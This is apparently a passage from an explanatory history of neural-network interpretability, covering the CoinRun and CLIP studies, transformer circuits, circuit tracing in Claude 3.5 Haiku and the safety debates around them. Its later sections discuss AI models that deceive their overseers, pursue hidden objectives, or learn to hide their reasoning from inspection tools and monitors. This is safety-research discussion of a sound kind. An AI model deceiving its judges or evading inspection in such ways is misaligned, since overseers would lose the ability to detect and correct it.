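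The trained network failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one case, a passing enemy hid a saw. The network had no memory, so it steered the character as if the saw weren't there, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another case, the network's estimate of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature.

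The researchers then tested their understanding by editing the weights so that the next layer could no longer receive the saw feature. Computing a − (a·v)v removes a direction v of length 1 from the activations a. For example, if v is 0.8A + 0.6B and the activations of A and B are 3 and 1, the value along v is 3. Removing v leaves activations of 0.6 and −0.8, which give a value of zero.

Over 10,000 levels, this edit raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent and had no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. This is good evidence that the feature was real and that the network used it. However, when the researchers made the saws invisible, the original network lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so the edit caused only about 39 per cent of the extra failures that invisible saws did. Further editing raised this to around half at most without damaging other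 abilities. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws, which an inspector who stopped after finding the saw feature would have missed.

Hilton and colleagues had also made the network easier to study. They left out memory to avoid having to look at several frames at once, so they did not test the methods on recurrent networks. They also removed residual connections and used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. Even then, nearly all the readable features were in the third layer. Feature visualization, which had worked well on InceptionV1, produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer.

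### Does varied training produce readable features?

The network located objects in its third layer, and the positions of objects varied from one game level to the next. The game used only a handful of visual patterns, which the earlier layers seemed to have memorised, and its rules were few and simple. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. If the data don't vary much, a network can do well by memorising them and doesn't need general concepts.

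To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how often eight features of each network consistently picked out the same object and affected the estimate in a sensible way. These are the averages:

| Levels used in training | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
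| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The networks that performed best on new levels also had the most readable features. But the readability scores were very noisy, and for one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5 per cent and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

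If varied training data makes models easier to interpret, this should help with language models, which train on an enormous variety of text. The same reasoning suggests that a model's handling of rare situations, which are often the ones safety inspectors care about most, could remain hard to interpret because the model has seen few examples of them.

Other researchers later found a different problem. When they moved the coin to random places in the level, an agent trained on the ordinary game ignored it and ran to the far right end. Like the agent in the maze with the red door, it had learned the wrong objective. Finding a coin feature that raises the agent's estimate of success would not have exposed this. The coin always marks the end of the level in the ordinary game, so one would expect such a feature whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or the end.

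### The missing San Francisco neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied the methods to CLIP, the OpenAI model that a paper label could fool. They studied the vision half of a large version of CLIP, a scaled-up ResNet trained to match pictures with captions. This tested the methods on a larger model with a different design and, indirectly, on language.

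The older methods worked quite well. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, most of the neurons were "readily interpretable" using feature visualization and the pictures that made them fire most. Some responded to art styles, particular emotions, or signs of digital alteration. Olah told 80,000 Hours about a neuron for yellow that also fires for the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". The early layers contained many of the same features as other vision models, which gives some further support for universality.

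These interpretations are looser than the account of the curve detectors. Olah gives the example of a "morning" neuron that responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes. The theme is sensible, but so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a misfire. Fortune (2021) reported that many of CLIP's neurons fired for several different categories, and that some seemed to represent a complex concept only when they fired together.

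The researchers found no neuron for San Francisco in CLIP, but the model could sometimes place photographs they had taken there in a particular neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They guessed that it stored this information as a direction across many neurons, or as some more complicated shape. Later work has made this guess more plausible. Sparse autoencoders have found many features that are directions, and in 2026 Fel and colleagues described the representation of a curve's angle as a loop.

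### Starting again with language

At Anthropic, Olah and his new colleagues turned to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. They published their first results in December 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021).

For each token in a sequence, a transformer stores a list of numbers, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to these lists. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and work on each token separately. The list for the last token then determines a score for every possible next token.

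The methods developed on InceptionV1 needed a lot of rethinking for transformers, partly because InceptionV1 has nothing like attention. Its neurons are also more natural units than the numbers in a transformer's residual stream. InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero for each neuron separately, which gives each one a distinct role. In a transformer, one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect any single number in it to mean something.

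Elhage and colleagues began with much simpler models, which had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers of each kind. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

to the residual stream, where xⱼ is the list for token j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to it, and the weights W determine what the head copies. With only one layer, the team could multiply the weights together and get tables that link tokens directly to other tokens. The tables might show, for instance, that if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the score of "mind".

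The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". The score is roughly the product of one number for "keep" with "in" and another for "keep" with "bay", and both are large because the head favours the correct phrases. This mistake can therefore be predicted from the weights. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues said there was no "algorithmic mystery" left in these models, but far too much in them for anyone to grasp at once.

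The two-layer models contained something more like a small program. Suppose a text reads "Vera Dunmore opened the door. Vera", with each word as one token. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's list, so the list for "Dunmore" records that it came after "Vera". At the second "Vera", a head in the second layer uses this information to locate "Dunmore" and raises its score as the next token. The team named these second-layer heads induction heads.

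In a demanding test of this explanation, the team gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the right places to copy from.

The team also saw many induction heads in large models, which partly answers Shah's question about symmetry by showing that language models repeat some of their components. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens. But the paper reports nothing like the fifty-fold simplification that rotated copies gave the curve circuit.

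The paper explained much less about MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, or about 117 billion in GPT-3. Because many attention heads interact with these layers, people could understand less than the remaining third without them. The most obvious way forward was to find MLP neurons that people could interpret, as in InceptionV1, but the team had found few. GPT-3's size was therefore only part of the problem, because interpretable neurons, the basic unit of the circuits work, had mostly failed to carry over.

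### Tracing circuits in Claude

Researchers responded by replacing neurons with the directions that sparse autoencoders find. They could often name these directions, but lost some accuracy by using them. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put an autoencoder with 16 million directions into GPT-4, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing. Autoencoders for large models also take a lot of computing to train, because each one typically has more parameters than the layer it is used to explain.

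The San Francisco problem also recurred. Often no small set of directions corresponds to the concept a researcher wants, and the directions an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. In one case, autoencoders trained on chat conversations had a good direction for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general text did not.

By 2025 Anthropic could trace parts of the calculation in a model it was selling. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains the method and demonstrates it on an 18-layer language model. For one prompt at a time, the researchers draw a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and how they affected one another, with "error nodes" for whatever the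 replacement fails to capture. They then test the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

For example, when given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Like the edit to the CoinRun network, this tested whether an interpretation could predict behaviour, but in a far larger model.

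Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of planning. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. This shows that the method can detect some planning, although choosing a rhyme one line ahead is a very modest plan.

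The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That rate is impressive for research, where scientists can choose which examples to study, but poor for safety inspection, because the prompts that matter may be among the other three quarters.

The method also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so although Lindsey and colleagues had readable features for the MLP layers in 2025, they didn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues could explain attention but made little progress on the MLP layers.

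Filan was largely right about manual inspection. At one minute per feature, one person working full time would need nearly 280 years to name all 30 million. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this by examining only the features that matter for a particular prompt, much as Olah had suggested examining only the relevant part of a model. They still group related features by hand. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released tools that let anyone draw graphs of such features for popular models with public weights, so more people could share the work.

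### Memory, long tasks and other designs

Recurrence became a less pressing concern because transformers displaced most recurrent language models. A transformer accesses earlier tokens directly, so it doesn't need to compress everything into one running memory. Some newer models, called state space models, do have such a memory. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which certain interpretability methods developed for image networks and transformers also worked on state space models. These results are encouraging, but they cover only some of the methods and models.

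A related difficulty has grown as language models have become agents. Most interpretability research explains how a model produces a single prediction, but an agent's behaviour can develop over thousands of predictions. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers may need methods that follow a mechanism across many steps. As with the Game of Life problem, someone could correctly explain every token an agent writes and still not see what the whole sequence is for.

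Sharkey and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the research had covered three families of models: convolutional image networks, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. Reinforcement learning therefore remained a fairly small part of the field, although researchers had found chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement and plans by search. Models without visual features turned out to be the easiest item on Olah's list to answer, because text features are often easy to label from the passages that activate them.

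Opinions about scale still differed widely in 2026, even between Cammarata and Hilton, who had worked together on the CoinRun network. If Cammarata's "most neurons" means at least half, that share is more than 5,000 times Hilton's figure of under 0.01 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because they are counting different things, since a person can name a neuron without knowing how the network computes its activation or what later layers do with it.

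## How did interpretability become a safety priority?

By the end of 2021, interpretability was part of many plans for safe AI, a new company was investing heavily in it, and a large funder had asked for proposals, even though researchers had barely begun to try the circuits methods on language models. The findings in vision models contributed to this, but many of the arguments for interpretability predated them.

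### Eleven plans that need inspectors

Hubinger published his survey of 11 proposals for building advanced AI safely with the machine learning methods of the time less than three months after *Zoom In* appeared. All 11 depend on a person or another model inspecting a model's internals. Three have "transparency tools" in their titles, and three more mention them in their descriptions. The other five rely on relaxed adversarial training, which penalises a model when an overseer judges from its internals that it might behave catastrophically.

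Six of the plans build on amplification. A person answers questions with a model's help, and training teaches the model to give answers like the ones they produced together. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. For example, to judge whether a bridge design is safe, the person might ask the model separately about wind, traffic and the strength of the steel, then combine the answers. The next version learns to give the combined answer directly. In most of these plans the person and the model also do the inspecting, so the inspectors should improve as the model does.

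The eleven plans use inspection in five ways:

| Use of inspection | Plans |
|---|---|
| People check a model after training and discard it if they find a serious fault | Reinforcement learning with transparency tools |
| A person with a model's help checks at intervals during training | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight |
| Training responds directly to what an overseer finds inside the model | The five plans with relaxed adversarial training; narrow reward modelling |
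| Inspectors confirm that a certain kind of thinking is absent | Microscope AI; STEM AI |
| Two models inspect each other | Debate |

STEM AI is a plan to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. Inspectors would check that it never reasons about anything else, in the hope that a model with no information about people would be much worse at tricking them. Hubinger pointed out that such a model might still build other models that do reason about the outside world. It also couldn't help with alignment research, which involves reasoning about people.

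In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and one can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive thinking inside the other. Hubinger worried that training them to do this would require examples of caught deception, so developers might have to produce the deceptive models they were trying to avoid.

Inspection affects the cost of a plan as well as its safety. If ordinary training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass inspection, developers could spend a lot of time and money without producing a usable model. Better inspection tools would allow more models to pass, so Hubinger repeatedly considered the quality of the tools when he assessed whether a plan could compete.

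The count of eleven out of eleven is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hubinger chose which version of each plan to assess and warned that the people who invented the plans might not endorse his versions. The DeepMind proposal behind recursive reward modelling, for instance, made feedback on a model's thinking optional and noted that it might be hard to give if the model wasn't very interpretable. Hubinger added the inspection because he thought existing plans neglected inner alignment, the problem of models that learn the wrong objective. He had made most of that argument in 2019, before the Circuits thread began. The survey cites the Circuits thread when it first mentions transparency tools, so the vision work seems to have served mainly as the best available example of something the plans already needed.

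### The case in January 2021

In January 2021, a writer on the AI Alignment Forum argued for transparency research in general, using the circuits research as the main example. The first of the writer's four reasons was that transparency would help with forecasting. Someone who understood how GPT-3 works could better guess whether learning to predict text might ever lead to general intelligence.

Interpretability also became a priority because there seemed to be no other way to guard against faults that emerge in training. Adversarial training can miss a failure, and formal verification requires a description of all possible inputs, which is hard to write for a system that can receive almost anything. The writer admitted that this argument was not a proof and that other people might think of something better.

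The writer also thought that exact transparency could let developers keep control of a system they had failed to align. For example, if they could read everything that a paperclip factory's AI had learned, and found that it had been learning about biological weapons, they could decide not to let it run the factory. Finally, the work would be worth doing even if advanced AI turned out to be safe by default, because it could help people use narrower systems for good causes and give newcomers a start in a science that was likely to grow.

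Rohin Shah summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter and agreed with much of it. He thought transparency helps directly with safety by making it easier to deal with emergent faults and by letting developers notice a misaligned system before they deploy it. He also agreed that transparency would be useful if AI systems did try to help their users, but for a different reason. Society would still have to govern such systems, and transparency could make it possible to give people a right to an explanation.

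Shah was less convinced that interpretability would help with forecasting. He said that to better forecast when advanced AI would arrive, he would first improve the inputs to an existing estimate based on computing power. This seems right for predicting dates. Understanding a model might help more with predicting what kind of system would come next, but the post gave no example.

Another commenter pointed out that the AI in the paperclip story might have no stored knowledge of biological weapons and still know enough simpler things to work out a plan for one after deployment. The inspectors would therefore have to understand what the model could work out from its knowledge, which is much harder than listing what it knows.

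The same commenter wondered whether the post was needed, since many safety researchers already thought transparency was useful. The commenter gave Paul Christiano as an example of someone who knew the subject fairly well but was less interested. The commenter thought few people worked on transparency because it didn't suit everyone's skills and didn't seem very useful until other alignment research had established what to look for.

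The post was probably most useful to readers who wanted to know what such work involved. It summarised the circuits method and illustrated it with a neuron that responds to black-and-white pictures. This neuron has large negative weights from neurons that respond to bright colours, so it seems to compute something like "none of these colours is present".

The writer also acknowledged the method's weaknesses. It might require too much computation on large networks, it assumes that a network has parts researchers can study separately, and people label each neuron somewhat subjectively.

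The post suggested ways to check the second and third of these. To see whether a circuit is separate, researchers could delete the colour neurons and measure how much worse the black-and-white neuron performs. They could also delete the whole circuit and see how well the network can still learn to tell black-and-white pictures from colour ones. If it learns easily, it must hold the same information somewhere else. To make the labels less subjective, they could train tiny networks on data generated from a known formula, so they would know exactly what there was to learn.

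### Olah's argument and a new company

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic with several colleagues. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2021, the company had 17 people and no office. Jaan Tallinn, who cares a lot about AI safety, led its first large investment round. Olah described Anthropic's "big bet on interpretability" as one of the unusual things about the company.

Olah's safety argument in the interview was mostly about "unknown unknowns". Developers can test for any problem they think of, but a more capable model may abruptly start to behave in ways that nobody thought to test. He also worried about models that do the right thing for the wrong reason. Language models already sometimes gave a wrong answer to a question that they would answer correctly if it were worded differently. Olah saw this as a small example of a system that has an ability but uses it for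 something other than what people want.

The argument holds even if interpretability only partly succeeds. In the best case, people would understand everything inside a very powerful AI system and know that it wasn't lying to them. If that proved too hard, they might still understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative. If that failed too, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would sometimes let them start again with a new model and would give society a better idea of how common such problems were.

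Olah thought this last use could matter a great deal, even to people who expected AI to advance quickly. In his view, companies and governments find it very hard to coordinate over an abstract danger, and much easier when they have concrete examples of models that have been manipulative or treacherous. Interpretability could therefore help by persuading people to slow down, even if it fixed nothing itself.

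Olah also had a reason for keeping the circuits work small. A colleague he respected had once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". If that were true, nobody should rely on it for safety, so Olah wanted to produce a few clearly correct results. He hoped they would show society that understanding networks was possible and therefore worth funding. The curve detector work was thus partly a demonstration for sceptics and funders, which helps explain why the team spent months on ten neurons.

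Olah acknowledged that he could point to cases where interpretability had revealed something worrying, but not yet to one where the discovery had led anyone to improve the system. He put his chance of success above 50 per cent, and said he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

Anthropic's plan to train large models in order to study them also carried a risk, and Wiblin asked whether it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Olah answered that other people would build large models anyway, and that safety researchers without close access to them would be working on models one to three years out of date. He gave the CLIP study as an example of research that had needed a leading model. His argument is reasonable for a small laboratory in 2021, which could have only a marginal effect on the pace of AI development, but it is weaker for a leading laboratory, which Anthropic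 later became.

### A call for proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, included interpretability among four research directions it offered to fund. The others were measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited anyone, inside or outside universities, to apply for up to $1 million over two years.

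Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, were worried about AI systems gaining power in ways nobody intended. They listed several ways training on human feedback might lead to this. People may be unable to judge complicated behaviour, or a model may deliberately deceive the people judging it. A model may also pursue the wrong objective once it leaves training, whether or not it hid that objective earlier. Beckstead and Bergal hoped interpretability would reveal failures nobody had anticipated and help ensure that a model would not pursue a bad objective in a new situation.

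Olah wrote *Interpretability*, the part of the call that described the research. He divided safety problems into known and unknown. Developers can easily test for a known problem and can hope to fix it with human feedback, but nobody had a clear plan for handling problems that people didn't think to test for. Software engineers deal with such problems partly by reading and reasoning about code, and Olah wanted auditors to be able to do the same with a neural network.

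His evidence came from CLIP, in which researchers had found neurons related to age, religion, disability, pregnancy and several other characteristics that the law often protects. They could also see some of these neurons' effects. A neuron for Asian culture made CLIP more likely to choose the phrase "I feel pressured". Studies of bias usually look at a few categories, such as race and gender, so this was a modest example of inspection finding things that a standard test might have missed.

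Olah required that projects explain a network's weights as algorithms people can understand, and that they be able to find algorithms nobody had predicted. The methods should work on widely used networks and have a plausible path to explaining an entire network. They could take a lot of human effort, as long as that effort didn't grow exponentially with model size. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a vaguer account of the whole.

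The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely, which the call defined in three ways. The first resembles a proof by induction. Researchers assume that their account of every neuron in one layer is correct, and show that the weights must then produce the features they claim to see in the next layer. If they can do this for every layer, starting from the pixels, they have explained the network. Olah noted that researchers might later use the same procedure to verify some claims about safety.

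The second was to explain every weight. In InceptionV1, the weights from one wheel neuron to one car neuron should be positive at the bottom of the patch and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. The third was to rebuild the network by hand without looking at the original. Olah wrote that researchers had roughly done all three for the curve circuits. That is somewhat generous for the third, because the hand-made version had trouble with colour and texture.

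He also explained why neurons with several meanings would be a problem for auditors. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor would probably report bias. If a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't say what the connection is for. He therefore called for ways to measure this mixing, to train networks with less of it, or to "unfold" a network into a larger one without the mixing. Sparse autoencoders later became the most popular way to attempt this unfolding.

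The call also asked for work on larger models. As a hypothetical example of success, Olah described finding that 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons handled all its social reasoning, so that any attempt to mislead people would show up there. Auditors would still need good evidence that the rest of the model did no such reasoning. His team's failure to find a San Francisco neuron in CLIP suggests this would be hard to show.

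### Why Christiano wanted to start small

A week after the call came out, Paul Christiano's *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) explained why he found this research exciting. Several of the plans in Hubinger's survey drew on his work on amplification, but he called his remarks off-the-cuff and said he was not an expert in interpretability. He was most afraid that a powerful AI would deliberately do something destructive, and he doubted that this would surprise people who had a reasonably complete account of how the AI was thinking.

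The simplest benefit of interpretability was therefore a warning. Interpretability also had a role in many proposals for training safe AI, which made it look important even though nobody knew which proposals would work. Christiano shared the worry that training against an interpretability tool would teach models to hide their reasoning from it. But a warning doesn't require training against the tool, and people could learn a great deal from weaker models that can't hide anything.

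Most critics of the circuits work asked whether it would scale. Christiano thought researchers should mostly ignore that question for the time being. In his view, they almost never understood anything well, even in small models, so the problem was not that good methods were too slow for large ones. He was therefore most excited by work toward "an extremely detailed mechanical understanding" of a tiny part of a network.

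Christiano had two further reasons not to worry. If people could reliably work out what a piece of a network does, he expected that computers could eventually do the same, efficiently enough for the largest models. He also expected each new example to teach researchers something about how networks are organised, which would make the next one easier. He said that if researchers had studied many small circuits and the work wasn't getting any easier or teaching them anything general, he would change his mind and think they should start to focus on scale.

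An experiment at the end of *Curve Circuits* impressed Christiano most. Silencing a set of curve neurons in InceptionV1 reduced accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and replacing them with a hand-written version recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Christiano thought that replacing part of a network without making the network worse was the right test of whether anyone understood that part.

He didn't think this experiment had passed the test. The sample was small enough that the effect could be noise, though he doubted all of it was. Recovering half the loss might also be easier than it sounds. Later layers learned to work with curve neurons that sometimes fire, so silencing those neurons completely could do unusual damage. A crude substitute that only got their average behaviour right might undo much of that damage without detecting curves. If the substitute did as well as the original, this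 explanation would no longer work.

Christiano thought the team had made the task harder than necessary by copying the network's own structure and setting every weight by hand, when they could have written any efficient function of the earlier neurons. Olah had also avoided looking at the original while he first built the replacement. This was a sensible way to prevent cheating, but Christiano wanted researchers to compare the two versions repeatedly and learn from every difference. He suggested "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a first project for someone new to the field, followed by another neuron of similar difficulty.

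Olah expected stronger models to be easier to interpret, at least up to a point, while Christiano thought small models were more likely to be tractable. In larger models, the clearest parts might become clearer while the most obscure parts, which safety researchers need to understand, became more obscure. A researcher who found some very clear neurons in a larger model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the whole model was easier to interpret. Christiano had done almost no interpretability research, and said that Olah's experience might well count for more.

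### Too late, or not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, predicted that Olah's work would achieve much too little and arrive much too late. He said this in an online discussion with mostly anonymous researchers in September 2021. He thought that when a dangerous system appeared, interpretability researchers would have an interesting picture of some pattern in one of its layers, but wouldn't know whether the system was planning to kill people. He still considered Olah exceptional for working towards something important, and thought most other safety research was pointless or predictable.

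One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky didn't deny that this works over decades, but replied that the two of them probably disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. He also doubted that more money would help, because it seemed to produce more low-quality papers. This criticism applied directly to the kind of grants Open Philanthropy announced the following month.

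Yudkowsky disagreed with Olah and Christiano about more than speed. The other two valued interpretability largely for the warning it could give. Yudkowsky expected that if one developer noticed the danger and stopped, another would build a similar system within three months to two years. A warning helps if people can use the extra time to fix the problem, and he saw no sign that they would know how. Someone who expects slower progress, or more cooperation between developers, has good reason to value the warning more than he did.

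Ben Pace commented in 2019 that it is typically very hard to secure code that somebody else wrote without security in mind, which raises a more practical doubt. Olah's text for the call relied on the comparison with software, which people can reason about because they can read it. But readable programs also contain serious faults. For example, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, had been in the public code for about two years when programmers discovered it in 2014.

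Even a perfect translation of a neural network would therefore leave auditors with a huge program that no one had designed to be safe. That program would still be much more useful to them than a table of numbers, so Pace's point is no reason to give up on interpretability, but it does count against measuring a network's safety by how much of it people understand. The audits of 2026 gave this some support, because AI agents often found evidence of a hidden behaviour and failed to recognise it.

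### Which came first, the findings or the priority?

Safety researchers already had reasons to value interpretability in 2019, so the dates don't support a simple account in which the discovery of curve detectors drew their attention and then money. That year, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, and Hubinger wrote about both relaxed adversarial training and Olah's four uses for interpretability. The argument that behaviour is poor evidence about a deceptive model doesn't depend on findings about InceptionV1. By January 2021, few readers may still have needed persuading that transparency was useful.

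The findings had more influence on whether people thought the work could be done. Christiano provides the best evidence of this, since the January commenter had named him as someone less interested in transparency. In November he wrote that he was significantly more interested and optimistic than four years earlier, and gave Olah a lot of the credit. He would have expected the neurons of existing networks to be much more mixed up than they were, and he took the successful replacements as a sign that he had been wrong. Because he was comparing his views with those he held in 2017, some of the credit may belong to Olah's earlier work, but the reason he gave came directly from the circuits results.

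The findings also gave funders something definite to ask for. Almost everything in Olah's description of the research, from features and circuits to the three definitions of full understanding, came from the work on InceptionV1. Without that work, Open Philanthropy might well still have included interpretability in its call for proposals, since the safety arguments already existed, but applicants would have had a much vaguer idea of what would count as success.

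The Circuits articles also gave newcomers examples and working code, which were more useful to them than the general claim that transparency matters. Several of the articles came with programs that readers could run to reproduce the results, and Olah recommended studying a new feature or circuit as a first project because it was fairly certain to produce something interesting. Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, linked to both his text and Christiano's comments when it invited people to a research programme on interpretability in October 2022. Beginners' guides to studying transformers followed within a few months.

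Some of the growth had other causes. GPT-3 made powerful AI seem closer when it appeared in mid-2020, and Anthropic brought money and large models to the field. Olah was also involved in nearly every step. He led the vision research, supplied the safety arguments that Hubinger wrote up, co-founded Anthropic and wrote the funder's description of the work. These events are therefore at least as much evidence of one persuasive researcher's influence as of separate groups reaching the same conclusion.

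The circuit findings gave people who already feared mesa-optimizers and deceptive plans a new reason to think that networks could be inspected. The findings gave no new evidence that inspection would catch either one, which was the question that had first made interpretability attractive. Nobody had found a mesa-optimizer or a deceptive plan inside a network.

### Full understanding or useful tools?

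By 2025, interpretability was an established part of safety research, and debate was mainly about its goals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published that April, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. He wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and urged other companies to assign more people to interpretability. He also supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a longer lead might give interpretability time to mature.

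Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less ambitious in the same year. In March, it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that much simpler probes were better at recognising harmful requests. In December, the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a more pragmatic approach: start from a specific safety problem, choose a task on which progress can be measured, and use the simplest method that works, even if that method explains little about the network.

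The DeepMind team's plan was close to what Olah had described in 2021 as a fallback, in which people catch some problems some of the time. The case for this plan is strong if powerful systems are only a few years away, because a method that improves today's safeguards is more useful than a complete theory that arrives too late. But researchers who always choose the simplest working tool may never develop the understanding needed to catch a model that has learned to evade simple tools.

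Both sides can cite results from 2026. In the largest set of auditing games, the most helpful tools didn't examine the model's internals, which favours researchers who care only about what works. But the AI Security Institute's warning that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor favours those who want to read the internals.

Christiano said in 2021 that researchers pursuing the ambitious programme should worry about scale if they studied many small circuits and the work did not get easier. By 2026 they had studied a great many with far better tools, but Cammarata and Hilton still disagreed enormously about how much of the best models anyone understood.
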